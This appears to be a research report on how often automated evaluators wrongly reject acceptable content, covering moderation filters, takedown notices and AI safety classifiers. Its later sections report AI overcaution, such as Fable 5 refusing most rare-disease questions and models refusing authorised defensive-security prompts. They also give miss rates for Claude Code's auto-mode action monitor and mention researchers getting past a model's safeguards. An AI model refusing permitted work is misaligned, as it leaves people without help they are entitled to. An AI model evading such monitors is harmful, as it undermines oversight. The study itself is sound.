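**Unfamiliar dialects.** A classifier learns what is offensive from examples labeled by people, who can misread a dialect they don't speak, and it reproduces their mistakes. Sap and colleagues found that annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told it was probably in African American English, which is good evidence that part of the bias against the dialect came from the labels.

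**Reclaimed slurs and counter-speech.** Some people use slurs against their own group affectionately or with pride, and others quote abuse to condemn it. In both cases, the words are the same as in an attack. In Wang and Song's test, MiniMax M3.1 Flash wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate speech to challenge it, sometimes even when its output identified the abuse as a quotation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated slurs as harmful even in sentences that praised the group, according to a summary of Fasching and Lelkes' work by their school, the Annenberg School for Communication.

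*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models, most of them from 2024, on 300 posts containing slurs against Black people, gay people or women. Members of those groups had judged whether each use was reclaimed. The models' agreement with the majority judgment ranged from slightly worse than chance to modest, and was worst for the n-word. WildGuard, a safety model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every hostile one, so it was responding to the slur regardless of how the writer used it. However, its developers built it to check requests to chatbots, and it is poorly suited to social media posts.

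The human judgments are also an unreliable standard. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected them from 21 members of the affected communities, who often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.06 for the n-word, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models did worst on the n-word, the slur on which community members agreed least. This weakens the evidence that the models misjudge Black users' posts in particular, and for many of these posts no one can say with confidence whether a removal would be wrongful.

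The annotators also said whether they would report each post if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author did not. For posts with the slurs against Black people and gay people, Perspective's scores were closer to the annotators' answers about outsiders than to their answers about members.

Moderation software often performs worse outside English, and the amount of training data can vary widely between dialects of the same language. A well-known case is Meta's treatment of Arabic during the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021. Meta commissioned a review from BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights, which concluded in September 2022 that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content per user, and had left up more rule-breaking content in Hebrew.

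BSR gave several reasons. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so its software searched Arabic posts more thoroughly. The Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, partly because the dialect is less common and partly because the training data came from reviewers who didn't always understand it. Meta also sent some Arabic posts to reviewers who spoke a different dialect.

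One error began when a contractor's employee added the hashtag #AlAqsa to a list of blocked terms, which hid it from search results. The employee had taken the term from an American government list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigades, an armed group. Al-Aqsa is also the name of one of Islam's holiest mosques, where some of the events people were posting about had taken place.

BSR found no intentional bias. Its conclusions are stronger evidence than a comparison of removal counts, because it had access to Meta's internal data and considered both wrongful removals and failures to remove violating posts. But the public report gives only the direction of the differences, not their size, so we can't use its findings in a calculation like the one at the start of this section.

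**Rules that burden one group.** A rule that applies to everyone can still affect some groups far more than others. Meta bans praise of organisations it classes as dangerous, and its list draws on American terrorism law. BSR noted that this affects Palestinians more than Israelis, because Hamas, which governed Gaza, is on the list, and people there had reason to discuss it. Removing a post that breaks such a rule is not wrongful as this report uses the term, so neither an identity swap nor a random audit would detect the unequal effect.

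Rules can also depend on a distinction that software makes poorly. Facebook allows nudity in images of gender-affirming surgery, but a filter that checks only the image may not distinguish this from other nudity. Few people besides transgender users and their doctors have reason to post such pictures, so most of these mistaken removals affect them.

Documentation of the Syrian war has suffered in the same way. YouTube bans extremist propaganda but permits violent footage that documents events, and the two can contain identical scenes. In 2017 YouTube began using machine learning to find extremist videos, and channels that had recorded the war then began to disappear. Human Rights Watch reported in 2020 that the Syrian Archive, which preserves such material for use as evidence, had saved nearly 1.75 million YouTube videos by June of that year. The archive estimated that 21% of them, more than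 360,000, were no longer available on the site. The number of wrongful removals is unknown, because some uploaders deleted their own videos and some of the footage was propaganda that broke the rules.

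## Why do filters remove too much, and what has reduced it?

Filters often remove too much because the companies that run them lose more when a filter misses a prohibited post than when it removes a permitted one. Meta reported far fewer mistakes in 2025 after it began requiring more certainty before removing a post. But it also removed much less, and violent content became more common on Facebook. European copyright law also restricts automatic blocking, though there is little evidence yet of how much this reduces wrongful removals.

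In the passages on copyright, a removal is wrongful if the post was legal. Elsewhere, it is wrongful if the post followed the platform's rules.

### When to remove a post that is probably acceptable

Even a well-designed filter will sometimes remove posts that are probably fine. Let *p* be the probability that a post breaks a rule, *W* the cost of a wrongful removal and *M* the cost of a miss. Removing the post has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*, because removal is a mistake only if the post is acceptable. Leaving it up has an expected cost of *pM*. Removal is therefore cheaper when

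$$(1-p)W < pM, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{W}{W+M}$$

This assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general theory.

If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrongful removal, the threshold for removing a post is a 10% chance that it breaks a rule. Of ten posts that each have that chance, about nine are acceptable. Removing all ten causes about nine wrongful removals, which is as bad as the one miss caused by leaving them all up. A platform might reasonably think a miss is even worse than that for suspected images of child abuse, and less bad for mild insults.

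Most of the posts that a filter with a low threshold removes can still break the rules, because many will be far above the threshold. For example, if a filter removes 900 posts that are each 99% likely to break a rule and 100 that are each only 10% likely to, about 90% of its removals will be correct.

| Probability of a violation | Posts removed | Correct removals | Wrongful removals |
|---|---|---|---|
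| 99% | 900 | 891 | 9 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 901 | 99 |

The filter's precision is 90%, but 90 of its 99 wrongful removals are doubtful posts. Raising the threshold to leave those posts up would prevent 91% of the wrongful removals and lose only about 1% of the correct ones. But if missing a violating post really is nine times as bad as a wrongful removal, the two thresholds are equally good. So we can't tell from precision alone whether a platform has set its threshold well.

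The formula also depends on the filter's probabilities being accurate. If a filter gives a 10% probability to posts that break the rules 30% of the time, even a sensible threshold will produce bad decisions. *Safety-Flag* (2026), which tested language models as content moderators, found that rescaling the models' confidence scores made the scores more accurate without changing any model's verdicts. It also found that OLMo-2-7B did best overall when no more than 5% of content was harmful, but that models with lower miss rates did better if a miss was counted as ten times as bad as a false alarm.

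### Who pays for the mistakes?

A low threshold is justified if a miss does much more harm than a wrongful removal, counting the harm to everyone. But a company may also choose one because misses harm the company, while wrongful removals harm its users.

Suppose both errors do equal harm, so the right threshold is 50%. The company bears the whole cost of a miss but only a share *s* of the cost of a wrongful removal. Its own costs are lowest at a threshold of

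$$\frac{sW}{sW+M}$$

| Share of wrongful-removal costs that the company bears | Threshold that suits the company |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 0% | 0% |

In the last row, the company does best by removing anything with the slightest chance of breaking a rule. No large platform goes that far, since it would lose the posts that attract its users and advertisers. The company's preferred threshold can also be too high. If it bore the full loss from wrongful removals but only a tenth of the loss from misses, it would prefer a threshold of 91% and leave up a great deal that it ought to remove.

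An outsider who sees only the threshold can't tell which explanation applies. For example, YouTube may have been right about the relative harms when it chose to over-enforce its child safety rules in 2020.

American copyright law gives platforms a clearer reason to over-remove. The safe harbour in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects a platform from paying damages for its users' infringements if, among other things, it promptly removes material after receiving a valid notice. Karaganis and Urban write that services can examine the notices and decide according to their tolerance for risk. A platform that wrongly rejects a notice may lose its protection, and damages for wilful infringement can reach $150,000 per work. If it wrongly accepts one, the Act generally protects it from being sued by the uploader, provided it acts in good faith and follows the counter-notification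 rules.

The people who send notices also risk little. In 2007 Universal Music had YouTube take down Stephanie Lenz's 29-second video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song. Lenz sued, and in 2015 an American appeals court ruled that copyright owners must consider fair use before sending a notice. It also ruled that senders are not liable if they sincerely believe the use is unlawful, even if they are wrong. Content ID claimants can even profit from a wrong claim.

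European law has traditionally made platforms liable for illegal material that they know about and fail to remove. Germany's 2017 NetzDG law went further by requiring large platforms to remove manifestly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint. It set fines of up to €50 million for systematically mishandling complaints, but no comparable fine for removing lawful posts. The EU's Digital Services Act has since largely replaced NetzDG and gives users the rights of appeal described earlier.

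Platforms also remove too much because leaving up harmful posts draws more public criticism than removing harmless ones. A platform that leaves up a video of a massacre can expect news coverage, questions from legislators and calls from advertisers, while few people ever hear about a wrongly removed holiday photograph.

Some harms of removal are too spread out for a company to notice. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) describes research on nearly 10,000 Twitter accounts that had received copyright takedown requests. Their owners posted 3.2% fewer tweets afterwards. Many of the requests may have been justified, and the researchers did not examine what people had stopped saying. But when someone posts less after a wrongful removal, counts of removals don't include that harm.

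### Faulty takedown notices

In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2017) examined what happens when removal is the safe choice. According to Copyright Evidence's *Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017b)*, they randomly sampled 1,827 takedown requests from 288,675 notices covering a six-month period in Lumen, a public database of takedown notices. One notice can contain many requests. They compared the material each request targeted with the work it allegedly infringed.

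In about 4% of the takedown requests, the targeted material plainly wasn't the work in question. About 28% of the requests were of questionable validity. Google still acted on 97.5% of the requests it received, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*. Even if every request Google refused was questionable, about 26% of those it accepted would be too.

Some requests were questionable because they did not properly identify the work or the material, and others because the use might have been fair, which only a court could settle. It therefore does not follow that 26% of the removals were wrongful. The share of wrongful requests was probably above 4% but could have been well below 28%.

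Most of these requests came from automated systems. A second sample of 1,732 requests concerned Google's image search, where individuals and small businesses sent more of the notices. About 70% of those requests were questionable. One person had sent more than half of the requests, but more than a third of the rest were also questionable. Karaganis told TorrentFreak that people were on average even worse than software at sending accurate notices. He thought the main problem with automation was its scale, which had made meaningful human review difficult or impossible. Often, software both sent and received the notices, and nobody looked at the material.

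*Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection*, a critique from a copyright site at Nova Southeastern University, objects that the researchers looked only at notices in Lumen, most of which had gone to Google. This does mean that the 28% doesn't represent takedown requests in general, but Google received so many requests that the finding would matter even if it applied to no other company.

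### Platforms also leave up too much

Avoiding blame for misses can't be platforms' only aim, because they leave up much of the worst material. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that only about 20% of hateful tweets were gone five months after being posted. More severe tweets were hardly more likely to disappear than milder ones, and widely seen tweets were, if anything, less likely to.

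The study points to a commercial reason. Moderation costs money, and removing divisive posts can also reduce a platform's revenue because those posts often keep people reading. The study also calculates that moderating hate speech properly would cost far less than the maximum fines platforms face, which should make moderation the rational choice. Yet so much hate speech stayed up that platforms seem not to expect the maximum fine, or perhaps any fine. For them, the relevant cost of a miss is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

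*Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) found that most platforms typically take weeks to remove illegal content. In a simulation based on those delays, removing content after more than a couple of weeks made almost no difference to how far it spread. Faster removal would reduce the spread, but according to the study it may also lead to more wrongful removals.

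A platform can remove too much of one kind of content and too little of another because the consequences of a mistake vary by subject. A film studio that finds its film online can send a legal demand and sue, while the targets of a hateful tweet usually have no such power. A filter can also make both kinds of error, as Content ID did in the audit by Bechtold and colleagues. Changing the filter's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, a platform needs a more accurate filter or a better process around it.

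### Meta demanded more certainty in 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would remove less. It had been removing millions of posts a day the month before, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes, not counting its actions against large-scale spam attacks. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes what it changed:

- Software would keep searching for illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation. For less severe ones, Meta would rely more on users to report a post before it acted.
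- Meta audited its automated systems and turned off those that made too many mistakes while it worked on them.
- It raised the thresholds of other systems, gave some of them more information to work with and, in some cases, required several layers of review before removal.

Meta said these steps halved its mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported a fall of more than 75% on a weekly basis.

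Part of that fall would have happened even if Meta's software had become no more accurate, because Meta was removing far less. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reports that spam removals on Facebook fell from 730 million to 366 million between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Facebook acted on 3.4 million posts for hateful content, its lowest figure since 2018 and down from 22.5 million in the spring of 2020. If a platform removes half as many posts with the same precision, it makes half as many mistakes. Social Media Today made the same point when Meta published its third-quarter results.

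Engadget notes that Meta did not explain how it calculated the 50% figure. The later precision figures suggest that both causes contributed. By the third quarter of 2025, roughly one removal in ten was a mistake, compared with Meta's estimate of one or two in ten for December 2024. If the share of wrongful removals in the United States fell from 15% to 10%, Meta would also have had to reduce its removals there by more than 60% to cut mistakes by 75%. This is only an illustration, since the precision figures are worldwide and may cover different kinds of removals.

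At the same time, Meta rewrote its hate speech policy to permit some posts about immigrants and LGBTQ people that it had previously banned. Those posts no longer counted as violations, so we can't tell from the fall in hate speech removals how much of it came from higher thresholds.

### Did more violating content stay up?

Meta tracks the violating content it misses by estimating prevalence, the share of views that go to such content. In most quarters, it said prevalence was largely unchanged for most kinds of violation. Violent and graphic content on Facebook was an exception, and the changes added up over eighteen months.

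| Quarter | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | People shared more of it, and Meta was trying to make fewer mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Increased | Changes to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples |
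| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

By mid-2026, about one in 500 views was of violent content that broke the rules or needed a warning, up from about one in 1,500 at the end of 2024. Meta says the effort to reduce mistakes caused some of this increase, at least in the first half of 2025. It is unclear how much, because Meta then changed how reviewers labelled the samples, which makes the figures before and after the third quarter hard to compare. Wars and attacks also put more violent footage into circulation, whatever a platform's threshold is.

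Other categories moved less. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Social Media Today reports that the rate at which Meta's software found bullying before a user reported it dropped by 20% over three quarters. A policy of waiting for reports would be expected to cause such a drop, which means more people had to see the bullying before Meta acted.

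*Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for stricter moderation, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Meta's revised rules permit some comments that a campaign group would call hateful, so the finding is better evidence of what users encountered than of how often Meta's filters failed.

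Whether the trade-off was worthwhile depends on *W* and *M*. If Meta's thresholds were too low in 2024, raising them to the right level would have caused some increase in misses.

### A brief doubling of mistakes, then more AI

The bug that more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals in late 2025 lasted only briefly. If the number had doubled for three days, the quarter's total would have risen by only about 3%. Meta says its rate of mistakes was otherwise consistent. The bug is therefore not evidence that the 2025 reforms had failed, although people did lose posts because of it.

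In March 2026, Meta announced in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. In early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. Meta says it compares each system with its most experienced reviewers and will let AI take the lead only where it consistently does better than existing methods.

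By June, AI was handling 50% of Meta's content review tasks, and Meta planned to reach 90% by the end of the year, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. Meta had already begun using language models in 2025 to take posts out of reviewers' queues when a model was highly confident that they broke no rule. The models can therefore clear posts as well as reject them, and a larger share of the posts left for reviewers are violations.

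In July, a Meta spokesman said the new tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10% more violations (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*). This is a much smaller improvement than the 60% from the early tests, but that figure came from a single kind of violation. Still, changing a threshold cannot reduce both mistakes and missed violations at once.

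Meta's second report of 2026 offers some support. On Facebook, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta credits to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Precision was about the same as in late 2025 on Facebook and probably better on Instagram, but the precision figures are averages across every kind of violation and every method of enforcement, so they don't isolate the effect of the new AI. Meta also said in March that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence. If that AI misses the same violations as the AI that enforces the rules, the prevalence estimates will be too low.

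Users have complained mostly about lost accounts and failed appeals. Constantin describes Camille Hanson, whose English-teaching business had nearly a million followers when Meta flagged its accounts for deletion in March, citing fraud and deception. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. Meta says people still make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts, and that its older tools had banned all five of the accounts the New York Times asked about. The petition shows that the problem is widespread but not whether it has become more common, because a platform with billions of users could have 60,000 dissatisfied users at almost any error rate.

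### European limits on upload filters

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive initially seemed likely to make over-removal worse. It makes large sharing platforms directly liable when users upload copyrighted works without permission. To avoid liability, a platform must do its best to obtain licences and to block works that copyright owners have identified to it. It must also remove any works they report later and try to keep them from being uploaded again. A platform the size of YouTube can do this only with software.

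The same article says that platforms must not block lawful uploads, including quotations, reviews and parodies. Copyright owners must justify their requests, and a person must review the decision when a user complains. But a platform that blocks too little may owe damages to a film studio, while the directive sets out no equivalent payment to a user whose parody it blocks.

Poland asked the EU Court of Justice to strike down the blocking requirement as a violation of freedom of expression. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (case C-401/19), decided in April 2022, the Court refused but interpreted the requirement narrowly. It accepted that platforms would need automatic filters and that these restrict expression. But it held that a filter which cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would be incompatible with freedom of expression. The law also cannot require a platform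 to block material if the platform would have to make an independent legal assessment to know that the material was unlawful.

The Court also noted that the wording requires platforms only to make their best efforts to block infringing works, but requires them to succeed in protecting lawful uploads. A complaint process is an additional safeguard and doesn't excuse a filter that blocks lawful material.

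The ruling sets no maximum error rate, so it is unclear when a filter distinguishes "adequately". Read literally, the ruling would prohibit automatic blocking of most short excerpts, because fingerprint-matching software can't recognise a parody.

Germany turned the principle into rules that software can follow. Since August 2021, its law has presumed certain uploads to be lawful, and platforms generally have to keep them online until someone has decided a complaint from the copyright owner. The upload must contain less than half of the original work and combine it with other material. The excerpt must also be short, or the uploader must have marked the use as legally permitted. An excerpt counts as short if it has no more than

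- 15 seconds of a film or video,
- 15 seconds of a sound recording,
- 160 characters of text, or
- 125 kilobytes of a photograph or graphic,

and if the uploader earns little or nothing from it. A filter can check most of these conditions without understanding the video. The platform is also not liable for a presumably lawful upload while the complaint is pending, which brings its cost of a miss close to zero for that period. It has to pay copyright owners for these uses, so they don't bear the whole cost of the presumption.

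The rule has a weakness, since 15 seconds is a small part of a film but can include the only goal of a football match. For such cases, a copyright owner with a good record can have an upload blocked at once if a person has examined it and declares that the presumption is wrong and that the upload would do significant commercial harm.

There is little evidence on whether the German rule has reduced wrongful blocks. YouTube's worldwide dispute rate was about the same in 2025 as in the first half of 2021, just before the rule took effect, but Germany accounts for too few of the claims to change that rate much. Also, in most Content ID claims the rightsholder leaves the video up and takes the revenue, so a rule about keeping videos online doesn't affect them. A good test would be to upload clips slightly shorter and slightly longer than 15 seconds, both in Germany and in a country without the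 rule. If the rule works, platforms should block fewer of the shorter clips than the longer ones in Germany, and treat the two lengths alike in the other country.

### Sending doubtful posts to people

The threshold formula assumes that a filter must either remove a post or leave it up. If it can also ask a person, it should remove fewer posts by itself. Suppose a wrongful removal costs 1, a miss costs 9 and a human review costs 0.5, and that reviewers are always right. The cheapest policy is then

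| Probability of a violation | Cheapest action |
|---|---|
| Below 5.6% | Leave the post up |
| 5.6% to 50% | Ask a person |
| Above 50% | Remove the post |

The filter would remove everything above 10% without a reviewer, but with one available it should not remove anything below 50% on its own. Real reviewers make mistakes, which narrows the range worth sending to them, and a platform that pays for reviews but not for wrongful removals will want fewer reviews than these thresholds call for.

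The arrangement also works only if the filter's confidence indicates which of its verdicts are likely to be wrong. *Safety-Flag* found that human review helped more when a model's confidence was a good guide to its errors. For hate speech, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* concludes that current models rank posts well enough for this purpose. It recommends that AI choose which posts people review, and that people make the decisions.

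In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted a picture on Instagram to raise awareness of breast cancer. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. Instagram's rules banned most images of female nipples but allowed them for health purposes, including breast cancer awareness. Its software removed the post anyway, failing to take into account the words "breast cancer" written on the picture in Portuguese.

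The user appealed to the Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions independently. After the Board took the case, the company admitted the mistake, restored the post and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board ruled anyway, in January 2021. It criticized the company for relying on software without enough human oversight to catch such an error. It recommended better recognition of text in images, appeals to a human reviewer for people whose posts software had removed, and regular audits of random samples of automated removals.

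Meta improved Instagram's recognition of text about breast cancer that July, so the software could send images with signs of that context to human review instead of removing them. The Board later reported that, over 30 days in February and March 2023, the change sent 2,500 posts to human review that Instagram would previously have removed automatically. Reviewers may still have taken some of them down, so the change probably prevented fewer than 2,500 wrongful removals.

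## How often do AI evaluators already reject acceptable outputs?

Measured rates of false rejection range from under 1% to nearly 100%, depending on the evaluator and what it judges. Anthropic found that the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions during its employees' everyday work. In an outside test, Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic chat model with unusually strict safeguards, refused 99.4% of questions about diagnosing rare diseases.

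### Medical questions that Fable 5 would not answer

A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that screens what users ask a chat model and what the model writes back. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI development. When a classifier blocks an exchange in Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model usually answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. In the programming interface for developers, a block can end the request without a fallback.

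Anthropic made the classifiers broad on purpose. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), they blocked almost all biology queries at launch because help with a biological weapon could be catastrophic and refining the classifiers first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a similar "safety margin" for cybersecurity, where the classifiers block requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these blocks false positives, and this section counts them as false rejections even though the classifiers worked as designed.

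At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes correct blocks, so the share of sessions with a wrongful block must be lower. But the rate could be much higher for people who work in biology. If 3% of sessions touched on biology and the classifiers interrupted all of them, those sessions would add only three percentage points to the overall rate.

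In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested the model on eight sets of medical questions through the API. They treated every question as legitimate because the sets consist of exam questions, research abstracts, medical images and lists of patients' symptoms.

| Question set | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| RareBench (rare disease diagnosis) | 1,115 of 1,122 (99.4%) |
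| PathVQA (images of diseased tissue) | 71 of 171 (41.5%) |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 200 of 1,000 (20.0%) |
| MedQA (medical licensing questions) | 222 of 1,273 (17.4%) |
| MedXpertQA, text (specialist exams) | 305 of 2,450 (12.4%) |
| MedXpertQA, images | 32 of 400 (8.0%) |

Fable 5 refused nothing in the other two sets, which cover radiology. GPT-5 and two earlier Claude models refused at most 0.4% of the questions in any of the text sets. The questions Fable 5 refused were often easy. It missed 258 MedQA questions, mostly because it refused, and the other three models all got 215 of those right.

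The refusals also clustered by subject. About 92% of the refused MedQA questions came from the part of the licensing exam that covers basic science, compared with 45% of the questions the model answered. On RareBench, Okonkwo and colleagues tried the 1,115 refused cases again with a plainer prompt, and Fable 5 still refused 1,011. It refused 99.7% of the cases from a collection dominated by inherited metabolic disorders in children, but only 48.8% from one where the cases it answered were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. (The paper attributes these two rates to the first prompt, but the rates for the four collections add up to the 1,011 refusals of the second.)

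An unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, found the same concentration in ordinary coursework. Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 multiple-choice questions, including all 15 in high-school biology, 9 of 15 in college chemistry and 11 of 15 in virology. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. The higher rate for high-school biology than for virology could be chance, with only 15 questions in each, but the classifier clearly did not block only advanced material.

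Anthropic updated the biology classifier in August 2026, after both tests, and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. That figure covers all blocks, including correct ones, so it doesn't give a new false rejection rate. Anthropic said everyday health questions and classwork should now mostly get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to a less capable model. Professional biologists therefore gained much less from the update than students did.

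Part of the problem may be that small classifiers judge technical questions poorly. Anthropic's earlier paper on the same approach, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports a false positive rate of 1.5% on a standard set of chemistry questions and 26% on a much harder set. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes and resisted attacks equally well. If that holds for newer systems, some false rejections come from using a small evaluator and would disappear with a larger one.

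### Does refusing more catch more?

A high rate of false rejection might be worth accepting if it came with fewer misses. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking 19 models for help with protein design. It used 47 sets of three requests. The task was the same within each set, but the target was (1) a harmless human protein, (2) a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or (3) either a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls. It also included 15 openly harmful requests that every model ought to refuse. The table shows six of the models.

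| Model | Refused: harmless human proteins | Refused: toxins and most dangerous organisms | Refused: openly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 10.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

The first column shows the false rejection rate, and the miss rate is 100% minus the last column. xAI's Grok 4.20 refused every openly harmful request and only 3% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless requests as Opus 4.6. The extra strictness had almost no benefit on this test, because Opus 4.6 had already refused everything in the two most dangerous groups.

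The middle column is harder to interpret because its requests are framed as legitimate research. A vaccine developer might have good reason to make one, so refusing them all isn't necessarily right. The test also leaves out people who disguise what they want, so it can't measure how well a wide safety margin works against them. Anthropic argues that the margin helps because someone who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only material that was probably harmless anyway.

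The results describe whole products, because a refusal can come from the model's own training as well as from a separate classifier. A classifier seems at least partly responsible for the Claude models' refusals, because 99.8% of them fell under the same stated reason, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign of a filter with a few stock responses. The four Claude models they tested refused 10% of harmless requests to predict a protein's structure but 84% of harmless requests to design an enzyme. The human proteins involved were no more dangerous in one task than in the other, so the kind of task must have caused most of the difference.

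### Cybersecurity defenders sound like attackers

Someone defending a computer network has to ask about malware and break-ins, often in the same words an attacker would use. For *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 prompts from an American student competition in which teams defend live systems. The organisers had authorised all of this work, so the researchers counted every refusal, and every answer too vague to use, as a mistake.

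Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. They refused 43.8% of prompts about making a system harder to attack, 34.3% of those about analysing malware and none of those about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

The models refused students' requests more often when the prompt mentioned authorisation (21.8%) than when it didn't (11.6%). Mentioning authorisation probably caused some of these refusals, because the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7% when Campbell and colleagues removed the explanation from the same requests. The models may have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who also make them. Students may also have been more likely to explain themselves when a request sounded dangerous, which would widen the gap.

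These models are now old, and the evidence on newer ones is mostly anecdotal. SC Media quotes an IBM security researcher who complained that Fable 5 rejected anything loosely related to cybersecurity, even reading a blog post. Anthropic later made the classifier stricter. The US government restricted the model in June 2026 after Amazon researchers got it to identify software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the new version would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no rate.

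Anthropic lists debugging, analyzing logs and taking malware apart to study it as benign uses that its classifiers should allow, and says any blocks of these uses are likely to be false positives. It also says it blocks a large fraction of "low-risk dual use" requests, such as those to look for vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, though its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.

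### Blocks on coding agents' actions

Anthropic and others have tested Claude Code's auto mode, which blocks an agent's risky actions and tells it why, on very different material.

| Test of auto mode | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions at Anthropic | 0.4% of 10,000 | 17% of 52 |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | – | 5.7% of 1,000 |
| Dangerous commands planted in front of paid testers | – | 11% of 1,053 |
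| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | – | 7% |
| Outside stress test | 20% of 111 | 81% of 142 |

The 0.4% is about 40 blocks out of 10,000 actions. Anthropic does not explain how it established that the actions were harmless. If it assumed that they all were, some of the 40 blocks may have been correct, which would make the true rate lower.

Only two of the five tests measured false rejections. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode to help Anthropic strengthen it, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic achieved this mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, which could reduce both misses and false rejections. But a classifier can also miss fewer attacks by blocking more, and Anthropic's announcement does not include a new false rejection rate.

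The stress test, as summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, covered four routine jobs, such as cleaning up old branches of a code project. The testers varied how precisely the user described the job, how much the action could affect and how risky the setting was. A Claude Opus model labelled the 253 actions as acceptable or not, with human verification. Auto mode blocked 49 of the actions, 22 of them wrongly, for a precision of 55%.

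Auto mode lets some actions through without consulting the classifier, including edits to files inside the project. Only 160 of the 253 actions reached the classifier, which blocked 32% of the acceptable ones and let through 70% of the unacceptable ones. These rates imply that 51 of the 115 unacceptable actions that got through never reached the classifier, so a better classifier could not have caught them.

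The 0.4% and 20% rates differ partly because Anthropic's figure comes from ordinary work, where it is usually clear whether an action is authorised, while the stress test consists of jobs designed to be borderline. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" may or may not authorise deleting a particular branch. Some of the 22 "wrong" blocks may only be cases where two Claude models read the same vague instruction differently.

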